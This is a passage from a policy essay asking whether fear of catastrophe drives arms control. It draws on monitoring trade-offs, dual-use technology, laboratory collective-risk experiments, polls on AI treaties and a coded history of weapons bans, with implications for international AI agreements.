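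One rival explanation is that governments tried to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for it in the records they searched. Each government tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

The naval treaties are a problem for the argument from fear. The powers limited battleships for over a decade, even though navies valued them and no battleship could destroy a state. Ease of monitoring explains this better than the scale of the harm, although the favourable ratio that Britain and the United States secured over Japan must also have helped. Even with easy monitoring, political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon the treaties in the 1930s.

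Coe and Vaynman mention another option, a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. This would have been much easier to monitor, because inspectors wouldn't have had to tell the two apart, but the economic cost could have been prohibitive. A ban on all advanced AI would have the same advantage and drawback.

### How much of the world's arming this explains

Coe and Vaynman report that the three arms races they studied (the Iraqi case, the interwar competition and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's inflation-adjusted military spending over the past two centuries. This figure does not measure how much spending the trade-off caused or how much states would have saved without it, because some spending would have continued under any realistic treaty and other obstacles may have blocked particular deals. Coe and Vaynman conclude only that the trade-off is probably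 responsible for a substantial portion of all failures to control arms.

The three cases were also chosen to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of state, so they are not a random sample. Still, the theory explains some of the agreements states made as well as those they didn't. The superpowers could monitor the SALT I missile limits by satellite, and they designed the INF Treaty's inspections to protect other secrets.

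Coe and Vaynman expect three things to ease the trade-off: better sensors, open societies in both states, which make each easier to watch from outside, and a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. In principle, such an inspector removes the trade-off altogether, but both states have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret. Iraq's experience with the CIA shows how that can go wrong.

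### When civilian and military technology look alike

The interwar powers could limit battleships but not aircraft, partly because of how each technology fitted into civilian life. Vaynman and Volpe generalize this into a theory of dual-use technology. They point out that nearly every weapon has some civilian counterpart, so dual use alone can't explain why some agreements fail. They look instead at two differences between technologies.

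The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. A warship has heavy armour and large guns, while a military drone may look like a commercial one. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, a state needs more intrusive monitoring to detect cheating. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. A nuclear plant is fairly isolated, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Inspectors checking a widely used technology may learn about many other weapons and products.

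| | Used for a few special purposes | Embedded across the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, with intelligence or restricted inspections: warships, combat aircraft |
| Military uses hard to tell apart | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | A "dead zone": cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

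Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 episodes. Five of these fell in the dead zone, and only one of the five produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its major verification problems. States reached many agreements, often without inspections, on technologies that are widely used but whose military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart. But victors imposed some of these agreements on defeated countries, and those cases are weak evidence of what rivals would accept voluntarily.

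Space technology is the most useful case, because it moved from the best category to the worst while the superpowers remained nuclear rivals. In the 1960s, US intelligence agencies were confident they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned strategic weapons in orbit without verification provisions. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armies and businesses had also come to depend on satellites for many more tasks.

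The superpowers then tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle wasn't a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information through inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

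Both sides recognised that an anti-satellite arms race could make conflict more likely, which is potentially catastrophic between two nuclear powers. In June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were making little headway, the same governments signed a second agreement limiting long-range missiles. It is hard to explain by fear alone why they agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons. The end of détente in December 1979 doesn't explain it either, because the anti-satellite talks had stalled before then.

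Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it. They reason that any sign of an AI system's purpose will lie deep in its code, and that states won't let rivals examine code that also runs many other systems. That conclusion seems too strong for their data, which exclude technologies that only enhance other weapons, as many military uses of AI do. Inspectors might also be able to check something other than code, such as the specialised chips that run the most capable models.

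As an alternative, they suggest limiting what states do with AI rather than what they possess. Other states can often observe the effects of an action even when they can't inspect the system behind it. But the authors acknowledge that states can then respond only after the damage is done. This could be tolerable for bounded harm, such as an autonomous weapon striking the wrong target, but it would be too late for catastrophic harm. The approach may therefore work worst for the risks that states most want to prevent.

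### Political upheaval as an opening

The technology and the scale of the danger often change slowly, so neither explains well why rivals reach a deal in one year and not in another. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) explains the timing through domestic politics. She argues that arms control agreements become more likely when a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes a rival harder to predict. She counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

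Uncertainty usually makes cooperation harder, but in her account its effect depends on what a state believed beforehand. A state that is 90% sure its rival would cheat has little reason to negotiate. If political change in the rival country reduces that confidence to, say, 60%, the state still expects cheating, but a deal may now be worth the risk if monitoring is strict. Vaynman calls this pathway "risking". The other, "hedging", begins with states that trust each other enough to rely on informal restraint. When one becomes less predictable, they put the arrangement in writing and add light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

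Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, from which the book grew, tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. As she expected, their effect on monitoring depended on how the states had previously regarded each other. The book's case studies include the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, a hedge during a period of reduced tension, and the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, a risk taken after a war.

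Vaynman's theory also helps explain why arms control advanced so far under Mikhail Gorbachev. She argues that governments are often poor judges of a new leader's intentions, but that the mere possibility of change can be enough to make an agreement worth trying, even if they don't recognise the leader as a reformer.

However, political upheaval is common and arms control is rare, so upheaval can't strongly predict any particular agreement. It can also destroy agreements, as it did the interwar naval treaties.

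If Vaynman is right, a change of leadership or a political crisis in the United States or China could create an opening for an AI agreement, even without new evidence of danger. But as long as each country expects the other to cheat, they would be on the "risking" path and need intensive monitoring, so the transparency–security trade-off could still block the deal.

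## Experiments: do people cooperate to avoid a catastrophe?

Game theory predicts what states will do if they understand their interests and act on them. Laboratory experiments can test whether people facing similar incentives behave as predicted. Most of the relevant experiments are about climate change, and the players are usually students who stand to win or lose a few dozen euros.

### The collective-risk game

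The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) introduced the standard design in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and sees what the others gave. If the account reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they didn't contribute. If it falls short, they may all lose the rest of their money.

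The researchers varied the chance of this loss and kept everything else the same, with ten groups at each level.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected payoff if nobody contributes | Payoff if everyone gives an equal share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

More groups succeeded when disaster was more likely, as the argument from fear predicts. But only players facing a 90% risk gained by reaching the target. Those facing a 50% risk broke even, and those facing a 10% risk were better off taking the chance, so failing to reach the target was sensible at the lower odds. A government that doubts a danger is in the same position as the 10% groups, however terrible the outcome would be.

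The failures at 90% are more worrying. Five of the ten groups came close to the target but missed it, although the players only had to coordinate. If the others were giving their share, a player who withheld the last €2 would swap a certain €20 for a 10% chance of €22, so cooperation was stable once a group achieved it.

A very small risk may have no effect on cooperation. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, studied an online game in which players contribute to a shared pot with no target to reach. Adding a slight chance of a severe loss made no appreciable difference to contributions, whether the loss would strike players separately or together.

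Communication seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations, even when they came from different cultures. Committed free riders, who leave contributing to others, didn't change their behaviour, but the more cooperative players were less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

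### When the threshold is uncertain

Players in the original game know exactly how much they need to contribute. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tests what happens when players don't know this, using a game based on Barrett's model of climate treaties.

In the experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

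If the threshold is exactly 150 chips and the group is on course to reach it, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95 but triggers a loss of €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 140 and 160, and the group is on course for 160, withholding a chip still saves €0.95 but adds only a 5% chance of disaster. The expected loss is €0.75, so the player gains by withholding. By this reasoning, cooperation should break down once the range exceeds about 16 chips.

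| Threshold, in chips | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results fit the prediction closely. With a range of 145–155, even the six groups that weren't completely safe had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. With a range of 140–160, every group suffered disaster.

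The players facing the widest range missed out on a lot of money. Each would have finished with €30 if everyone had contributed all 20 chips, and with €16 if nobody had contributed any. Only two of the 100 players contributed all 20.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does much less damage. In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that it didn't undermine cooperation. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 but everyone knows the threshold, a player who takes the group below it still triggers the whole loss. Even €10 is far more than the €0.95 the player saves.

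As in Barrett's model, a larger catastrophe can make up for an uncertain threshold. With a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, the loss would have to reach €95, more than six times the actual figure, before withholding a chip became unprofitable.

This suggests that leaders may have agreed to the nuclear sentence partly because it draws a clear line, as well as because the danger is so large. Each leader can understand what it would mean to let a machine make the launch decision, whereas nobody knows which advance in frontier AI would be catastrophic. The comparison is loose, because a state could hand over the launch decision and suffer nothing for decades, while players who miss a known threshold are certain to suffer a loss.

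Nearly everyone kept their pledges when the threshold was certain, because they would have hurt themselves by breaking them. When the range of possible thresholds was widest, fewer than one in five did. Non-binding political commitments may therefore hold well where there is a clear shared danger, and mean little elsewhere.

### Warnings that arrive late

Cooperation might recover if scientists could narrow down where a threshold lies, but their warning would come after years of uncertainty, when mistrust might already have set in. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether cooperation recovers after such a late warning in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, an experiment with 240 people at an Australian university.

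Their game resembled Milinski's, except that groups that fell short were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money. Players could also make proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a more precise range.

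| What the group knew | Average total contributed | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 throughout | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The number of groups reaching $120 rose from three to seven, but this could be chance, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe, the same number as without a warning, although it would have cost each member just $22. With the warning, most groups got near the middle of the danger zone but not past the zone.

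In Hurlstone and colleagues' model, self-interested players facing the full range contribute only about $11 in total. The actual players gave nine times as much. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when the damage is gradual. This is probably the nearest laboratory comparison between catastrophic and bounded harm. It supports a modest version of the claim, which is that fear of a catastrophe increases cooperation, but often not by enough to prevent one.

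### Smaller losses, free riders and private protection

Repeated smaller losses didn't teach people to cooperate before a catastrophe in an experiment by Milinski and Innocenti (2026), reported in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*. They had 540 students in Nottingham play the original game with a 90% risk of losing everything. In two-thirds of the groups, players also lost money every second round if the group was behind schedule. The loss was always £1 per player in half of these groups and rose from £1 to £16 in the others.

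Avoiding these losses cost nothing extra, because the same contributions counted towards the final target. Yet only 9 of the 30 groups facing the constant loss, and 12 of the 30 facing the rising one, avoided them all. Most groups reached the final target in every version of the game, and the smaller losses made no real difference to how many did. The losses also took money that groups would need later, and the four groups with the heaviest losses all missed the final target. Every group also faced the threat of the final catastrophe, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to bounded harm alone.

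About 35% of the players gave less than an equal share, usually from the first round on. Their groups usually survived because the other players paid more. Milinski and Innocenti call the low contributors "extortioners" because they profit by leaving others to choose between covering the shortfall and losing everything. In an earlier experiment they describe, players elected representatives to negotiate for them, and the representatives who did this earned the most for their own groups. Voters may therefore have reason to choose leaders who contribute less than an equal share.

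In this game, generous players can make up for a free rider because only the total contribution matters. Arms control often doesn't work that way. If one state connects an unreliable machine to its nuclear weapons, its rival can't remove the danger by being more careful with its own.

A player who can escape the disaster alone also has less reason to cooperate. Malthouse et al. (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, divided more than 7,500 people into groups of four, two richer and two poorer. Any player could pay 60 units for private protection, or the group could protect everyone for 160, or 40 each. About 62% of the richer players chose private protection, compared with 32% of the poorer ones, according to Corvinus University of Budapest's *Wealthy protect themselves from climate risks* (2026). Inequality within groups grew in all 34 countries.

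So even if a danger could destroy several states, some of them may not see it as shared. A government that trusts its missile defences, or expects its lead in AI to protect it, is in a similar position to the rich players. It may spend more on its own safety than it would have spent on everyone's safety.

### From students to governments

Experimenters can change one feature of a game at a time, so these studies are good evidence about how incentives and beliefs affect choices. It is much less clear how well the results apply outside the laboratory. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 studies in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* They think threshold games match treaty negotiations fairly well, but most of the studies used only students. Just 21 sampled groups with a direct interest, such as climate policymakers or people in affected communities.

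Players in most of the games cooperate by paying into a pot. States cooperate in arms control by forgoing an advantage, which people may find harder. Martin and colleagues cite tentative evidence that groups miss the target more often when players can also take money out. They also cite two studies in which cooperation in a game poorly predicted whether the same people would donate money for carbon credits.

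The collective-risk game differs even more from the situation of rival states. Players see every contribution, so nobody can cheat in secret. This leaves out the problem that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. A free rider in the game gains money but no power over the others, while a state that secretly arms may be able to coerce its rival. Players also have no allies to protect and no armed forces pressing for new weapons.

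These experiments show how people respond to thresholds and probabilities. But the "catastrophe" is the loss of a few dozen euros, so the results can't show whether the prospect of national destruction affects leaders differently from a large but bearable loss.

### Polls on AI agreements

Citizens seem more willing than their governments to limit autonomous weapons. In a University of Maryland survey, 74% of Americans wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Before answering, respondents considered arguments for and against the treaty, including that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Republicans and Democrats supported the treaty almost equally. Overall support had fallen from 81% in 2024.

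The United States has nevertheless resisted binding rules in Geneva, and public opinion is unlikely to be the reason. The survey also suggests that people can favour a treaty without fearing national destruction, since most uses of autonomous weapons would do bounded harm. But it doesn't show how much support would fall if a rival refused to join, because all respondents heard the same warning. A better test would tell a random half of respondents that Russia and China had refused to sign, and the other half that both countries had agreed.

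Pollsters have also asked Americans to weigh safety against competition with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters in an April survey preferred stricter AI rules, even if the country might lose its lead. The question was about domestic rules, which would bind the United States whatever China did. Taken literally, the answer goes further than support for a treaty, under which other countries would accept limits too.

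Few voters have probably thought it through that far. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably. Yet the same people preferred that multinational bodies and public–private partnerships govern the technology. They may see no conflict between leading and cooperating, or they may not have had to choose.

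Support also depends on how strict the limit is. In a survey of 1,007 likely US voters reported in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most favoured measures for safe deployment over either an outright ban or no regulation. A treaty that banned advanced AI altogether might be easier to verify, but it would probably be less popular.

In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, Li (2026) found that people who support international cooperation and think AI benefits society have more trust in many of the actors that might govern AI, including rival countries. People who already trust other countries may be more willing to work with them, so this doesn't show that promoting cooperation would create trust.

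Warning people about the danger may not be enough to win their support for restraint. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which describes a June 2018 survey experiment, concluded that communicating the risks of a US–China arms race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. For a binding agreement, one such trade-off would be letting foreign inspectors into American AI facilities in return for access to Chinese ones.

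## The list of weapons treaties, including bans on weapons with bounded effects

Governments were negotiating limits on weapons long before any weapon could destroy a state. If governments accept limits because they fear catastrophe, limits on nuclear weapons should have lasted better than limits on bullets, mines and shells.

Vaynman's count of about 225 arms control agreements covers only deals that rivals reached. A study by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the think tank CNAS is more useful for this test because it also includes failures. They list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, give the motive for each, and judge whether it restrained anyone.

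Of these attempts, 37 date from 1868 or later. Eight of the 37 aimed chiefly at strategic stability, and none of those failed from the start, although two later collapsed. Another eight aimed only to protect civilians, and four of those failed outright. These results fit the claim, but nine other attempts aimed only to spare soldiers needless suffering, and just one of them failed, the 1899 ban on gas-filled projectiles. None of those nine could have saved a state from destruction. Most of them covered weapons that armies could fight well without.

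### Coding twenty limits

The table below covers 20 types of weapon or attack from the CNAS list. It merges repeated attempts to limit the same thing. It leaves out export controls, regional zones, general rules, purely tacit restraint and two bans that have faced little test, on environmental warfare and on fragments that X-rays can't detect. The coding rule is as follows:

- **Harm** is catastrophic if the weapon could destroy a state or if the nuclear balance depends on limiting it.
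- **Military value** is high if major powers relied on the weapon when they negotiated, low if they had little use for it or a good substitute, and mixed if they disagreed.
- **Checking** is easy if other states could spot a serious breach from outside, and hard if they would need inspectors.
- **Major powers** are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, the two superpowers for two-party deals, or the leading powers of the day for treaties before 1945.
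- **A limit holds** if it still restrains most of those powers.

Occasional violations don't mean a treaty has failed. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Soviet breaches of two nuclear treaties ended neither one, and that Syria's use of chemical weapons didn't lead many others to do the same.

| Limit | Harm | Military value | Checking | Major powers bound | Does it hold? |
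|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Bounded | Low | Easy | All but the US | Yes, in spirit |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Bounded | Low | Easy | All but the US | Yes |
| Bombing undefended cities, 1907 | Bounded | Mixed | Easy | Most | No |
| Battleships, 1922 | Bounded | High | Easy | Five naval powers | No |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1936 | Bounded | High | Easy | All | No |
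| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Catastrophic | High | Easy | Three of five | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Catastrophic | Low | Easy | All five | Yes |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | Catastrophic | High | Hard | All five | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Catastrophic | Low | Easy | Four of five | Yes |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Catastrophic | High | Easy | Both superpowers | No |
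| Long-range missiles, 1972–2010 | Catastrophic | High | Easy | Both superpowers | No |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Catastrophic (disputed) | Low | Hard | All five | Yes |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–89 | Catastrophic | High | Hard | None | No treaty (disputed) |
| Incendiary weapons, 1980 | Bounded | Mixed | Easy | All five | No, mixed record |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Catastrophic | High | Hard | Both superpowers | No |
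| Tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, 1990 | Bounded | High | Hard | Four of five | No |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Bounded | Mixed | Hard | All five | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Bounded | Low | Easy | All five | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Bounded | Mixed | Hard | Two of five | No, only among members |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Bounded | Mixed | Hard | Two of five | No, only among members |

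Five of the nine limits on weapons with catastrophic effects hold, compared with four of the eleven on weapons with bounded effects. This modestly supports the claim, but it depends on two disputed entries.

The first is anti-satellite weapons. The table lists them as a failure because the superpowers never agreed on a treaty, while CNAS counts them as a success because both countries held back anyway. CNAS adds that rivalry among more powers now threatens this restraint. The second is biological weapons. A contagious agent might destroy a state, but it isn't clear that the weapons armies had by 1972 could have done so.

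| Choice | Catastrophic limits that hold | Bounded limits that hold |
|---|---|---|
| As coded above | 5 of 9 (56%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Count anti-satellite restraint as a success | 6 of 9 (67%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Count biological weapons as bounded | 4 of 8 (50%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

If incendiary weapons also counted as a success in the last row, the rates would be equal, at 50%.

Whether a limit holds tracks the weapon's military value much more closely. All six limits on low-value weapons hold, but only one of the five on mixed-value weapons and two of the nine on high-value weapons do. Ease of checking seems to matter less, since six of the twelve limits that are easy to check hold, as do three of the eight that are hard to check.

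Some of this pattern may be hindsight, because anyone who judges a weapon's value today already knows whether limits on it held. The exceptions are the two high-value limits that hold, on nuclear testing and on the spread of nuclear weapons. Both concern catastrophic harm, and both let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals.

### Scharre and Lamberth's criteria

Scharre and Lamberth divide the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects, and threats to stability or the social order. Feasibility depends on whether the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, whether states can comply in practice, whether they can verify one another's compliance, and how many states must agree.

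CNAS gives military value the most weight, following the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who each compared past attempts to limit weapons and found effectiveness to be arguably the most important factor. The size of the possible harm is only one part of a weapon's horribleness, and military value can easily outweigh it. CNAS observes that nuclear weapons are plainly more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have mostly given up chemical weapons in war, while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals because no other weapon can replace them.

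Complete bans have generally proved more feasible than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The interwar rules on submarines show why. They required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, which meant surfacing and giving up its main protection. Navies abandoned the rules once war came. Restraint in bombing cities also broke down early in the Second World War. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities for fear that Britain would respond in kind, but German bombers hit central London by mistake at night, and Britain retaliated.

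CNAS concludes from such cases that fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime far more than law does, and that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on whether it succeeds. Its evidence for the second point is mixed, though, because states have broken treaties in wartime and kept informal promises in peacetime, when promises are easier to keep.

A weakness of these criteria is that horribleness is hard to measure except by how states react, so it can explain almost any ban after the fact. Scharre and Lamberth admit that the process is "not always logical". They can't say, for example, why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war.

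### Expanding bullets and blinding lasers

An expanding bullet flattens or opens when it hits the body, which makes a larger wound. British forces in India used a version made at the Dum Dum arsenal. At the 1899 Hague conference, Britain opposed a ban because it wanted a bullet that would stop a charging fighter in colonial wars, but the conference adopted the ban anyway. Britain joined in 1907, and the United States never did.

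The ban on expanding bullets has no inspection system, but armies have largely kept to it for more than a century. It built on the 1868 ban on small exploding projectiles, which established that a bullet should disable a soldier without making the wound needlessly worse. Police forces and private owners still use expanding bullets, so armies can't regard them as useless or uniquely cruel. Ordinary bullets work well enough for armies, and a soldier who uses the banned kind can expect the enemy to do the same.

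Blinding lasers are a harder case for the claim because states banned them under the same convention in which talks on autonomous weapons have stalled. That convention works by consensus, and all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined its 1995 protocol banning the lasers. The need for consensus therefore doesn't rule out a binding ban on a weapon with bounded effects.

States gave up little by accepting the ban, however. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies can still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and put an enemy out of action in much the same way. The strangeness of the injury also helped the ban win support, although CNAS finds it far from obvious that being blinded is worse than being killed. Crootof has called the protocol a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. A good reason to agree with her is that autonomous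 weapons have no equally useful substitute that everyone would accept, so states would give up more by banning them.

No major war has tested the protocol properly either. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that if armies used lasers for other purposes and blinded people by accident, deliberate blinding would soon follow.

### Mines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines had military uses, and the states that valued them most blocked a ban for years. A 1980 protocol regulated how armies could lay them, to little effect. In 1991 an American veterans' group and the German organisation Medico began recruiting others to a campaign for a total ban. When members of the protocol's parent convention, which decides by consensus, met in 1995, only 14 governments supported a total ban. The following year the members adopted new rules that still allowed the mines.

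The campaigners and the sympathetic governments then left that forum. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that Canada hosted 50 governments and 24 observers in Ottawa in October 1996, and that its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. The treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines "under any circumstances", and gives them four years to destroy their stocks.

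Many of the same groups then turned to cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. CNAS notes that the United States and Britain reportedly dropped 2,000 cluster bombs holding 380,000 bomblets during the 1999 Kosovo war. Even at the official failure rate of 5%, that would have left almost 20,000 unexploded. In 2008, 94 countries signed a ban in Oslo.

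Simple slogans helped the campaigns a lot, and the drafters put the compromises in the definitions. The mine treaty allows anti-vehicle mines, including ones that explode when someone tampers with them. The cluster treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet is heavy, seeks out a single target and can destroy or disable itself. Australia insisted on wording that protected one of its artillery shells, which releases two anti-tank bomblets. Stigma and low value worked together because governments condemned a whole category in public and kept the parts they most wanted.

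The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, while Britain and France joined both. The United States argued that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula. CNAS suggests that many of the states that signed, in the calm after the Cold War, felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using.

Even so, the bans had effects that low value alone doesn't explain. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Global Rift. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States, although outside the treaty, stopped producing such mines and didn't use them apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The stigma therefore restrained at least one major power that had refused to join, though it did much less to restrain Russia.

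### States that wanted the weapons back

Since 2025, five European countries that border Russia have left one or both treaties.

| Country | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

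Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. It argued that it needed every means of deterring an aggressor and that Russia uses cluster munitions, according to NV's *Vilnius exits cluster munitions treaty, citing Russian threat* (2025). The five countries that left the mine treaty cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines.

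Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the mine treaty for the duration of the war. The other members rejected this, because the treaty has no provision for suspension and doesn't let a country withdraw during an armed conflict. The campaigners' annual report has since found that Ukraine uses the mines. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dropped the Biden administration's limits on where American forces could lay mines, according to Abramson. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) describes a three-year contract, signed in September 2025, for Israel to make cluster munitions for the United States.

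Mines are no less dangerous to civilians than they were in 1997, but they became more valuable to the governments that left the mine ban because a Russian invasion became easier to imagine. A small country could suffer losses from such an invasion that it can't recover from, and mines are a way to prevent one. Fear of catastrophe therefore led these states to leave an agreement, and it may do the same wherever a government believes that a limited weapon protects it.

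Russia's absence also mattered, because members had given up mines with no hope that the country they feared would do the same. The ban on leaving during a war was supposed to make the treaty hold when it mattered most, but it may have encouraged withdrawals. A government that thinks it might need mines in a future war has to leave while it is still at peace.

Both treaties have nonetheless survived, while several nuclear agreements haven't. The mine treaty still has 162 members, and the cluster convention has 112, according to the aid group DanChurchAid. No member of the cluster convention has used the weapons since joining, as far as Mines Action Canada can confirm. By contrast, the treaty on missile defences ended when the United States left it in 2002. But most of the states that stayed in the mine treaty don't expect an invasion, so they give up little by staying. The ban has held up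 badly among members that border Russia and fear attack. A ban on autonomous weapons that left out the major military powers could run into similar trouble, because its members would be most tempted to leave when war seemed likely.

### Weapons that nobody had yet

States have sometimes banned a weapon before anyone deployed it. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty bans military deployments in Antarctica, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and any weapons on the moon, and the 1971 Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, and all three remain in force.

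CNAS finds that bans on extending war into new places have succeeded only where the line was clear and the weapons would have had little military value. Missiles on land or in submarines could do almost everything a warhead in orbit or on the seabed could do, and do it better, and the treaties did not restrict those missiles. Neither superpower gave up much by agreeing to the bans, though the bans may have prevented an expensive competition in which each could have deployed orbital or seabed weapons for fear that the other would.

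A ban on a new weapon can fail when the weapon turns out to be highly valuable. In 1899 the Hague delegates banned dropping explosives from balloons. They didn't foresee how hard it would be to defend a city against air attack, or how much armies would want aircraft, and the restraint didn't last. They also banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but not gas from canisters, and Germany used that loophole in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an early ban should describe a weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol does, because technical details soon go out of date.

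One advantage of acting early is that no armed force has yet built its plans around the weapon. But governments may refuse to give up something whose value they can't judge, and AI is developing quickly enough to make that a serious obstacle.

The orbital and seabed bans also make the claim look stronger than it is, because they count as catastrophic limits that hold, although states gave up almost nothing by agreeing to them. If the comparison leaves out all six low-value weapons, two of the remaining six catastrophic limits hold, compared with one of the remaining eight bounded limits. This still slightly favours the claim, but a different judgement about whether a single limit holds could remove most of the gap.

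### The agreements that nobody tried to make

Any list of treaties has a selection problem. Historians can find the agreements that states signed and most of the negotiations that failed in public, but they can't easily find the limits that governments never proposed because they expected a refusal or didn't want the limits. CNAS calls arms control "the exception rather than the rule", and the 44 attempts it lists cover a tiny fraction of the weapons that states have built.

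Bounded weapons vastly outnumber catastrophic ones, so a long list of bans on bounded weapons proves little by itself about how readily states limit them. Suppose states had developed 10 weapons that could destroy a state and 200 that couldn't, and had limited 5 of the first kind and 20 of the second. The list would include four times as many limits on bounded weapons, but states would have limited 50% of catastrophic weapons and only 10% of bounded ones. Nobody knows the real figures, partly because nobody has settled what counts as a separate weapon.

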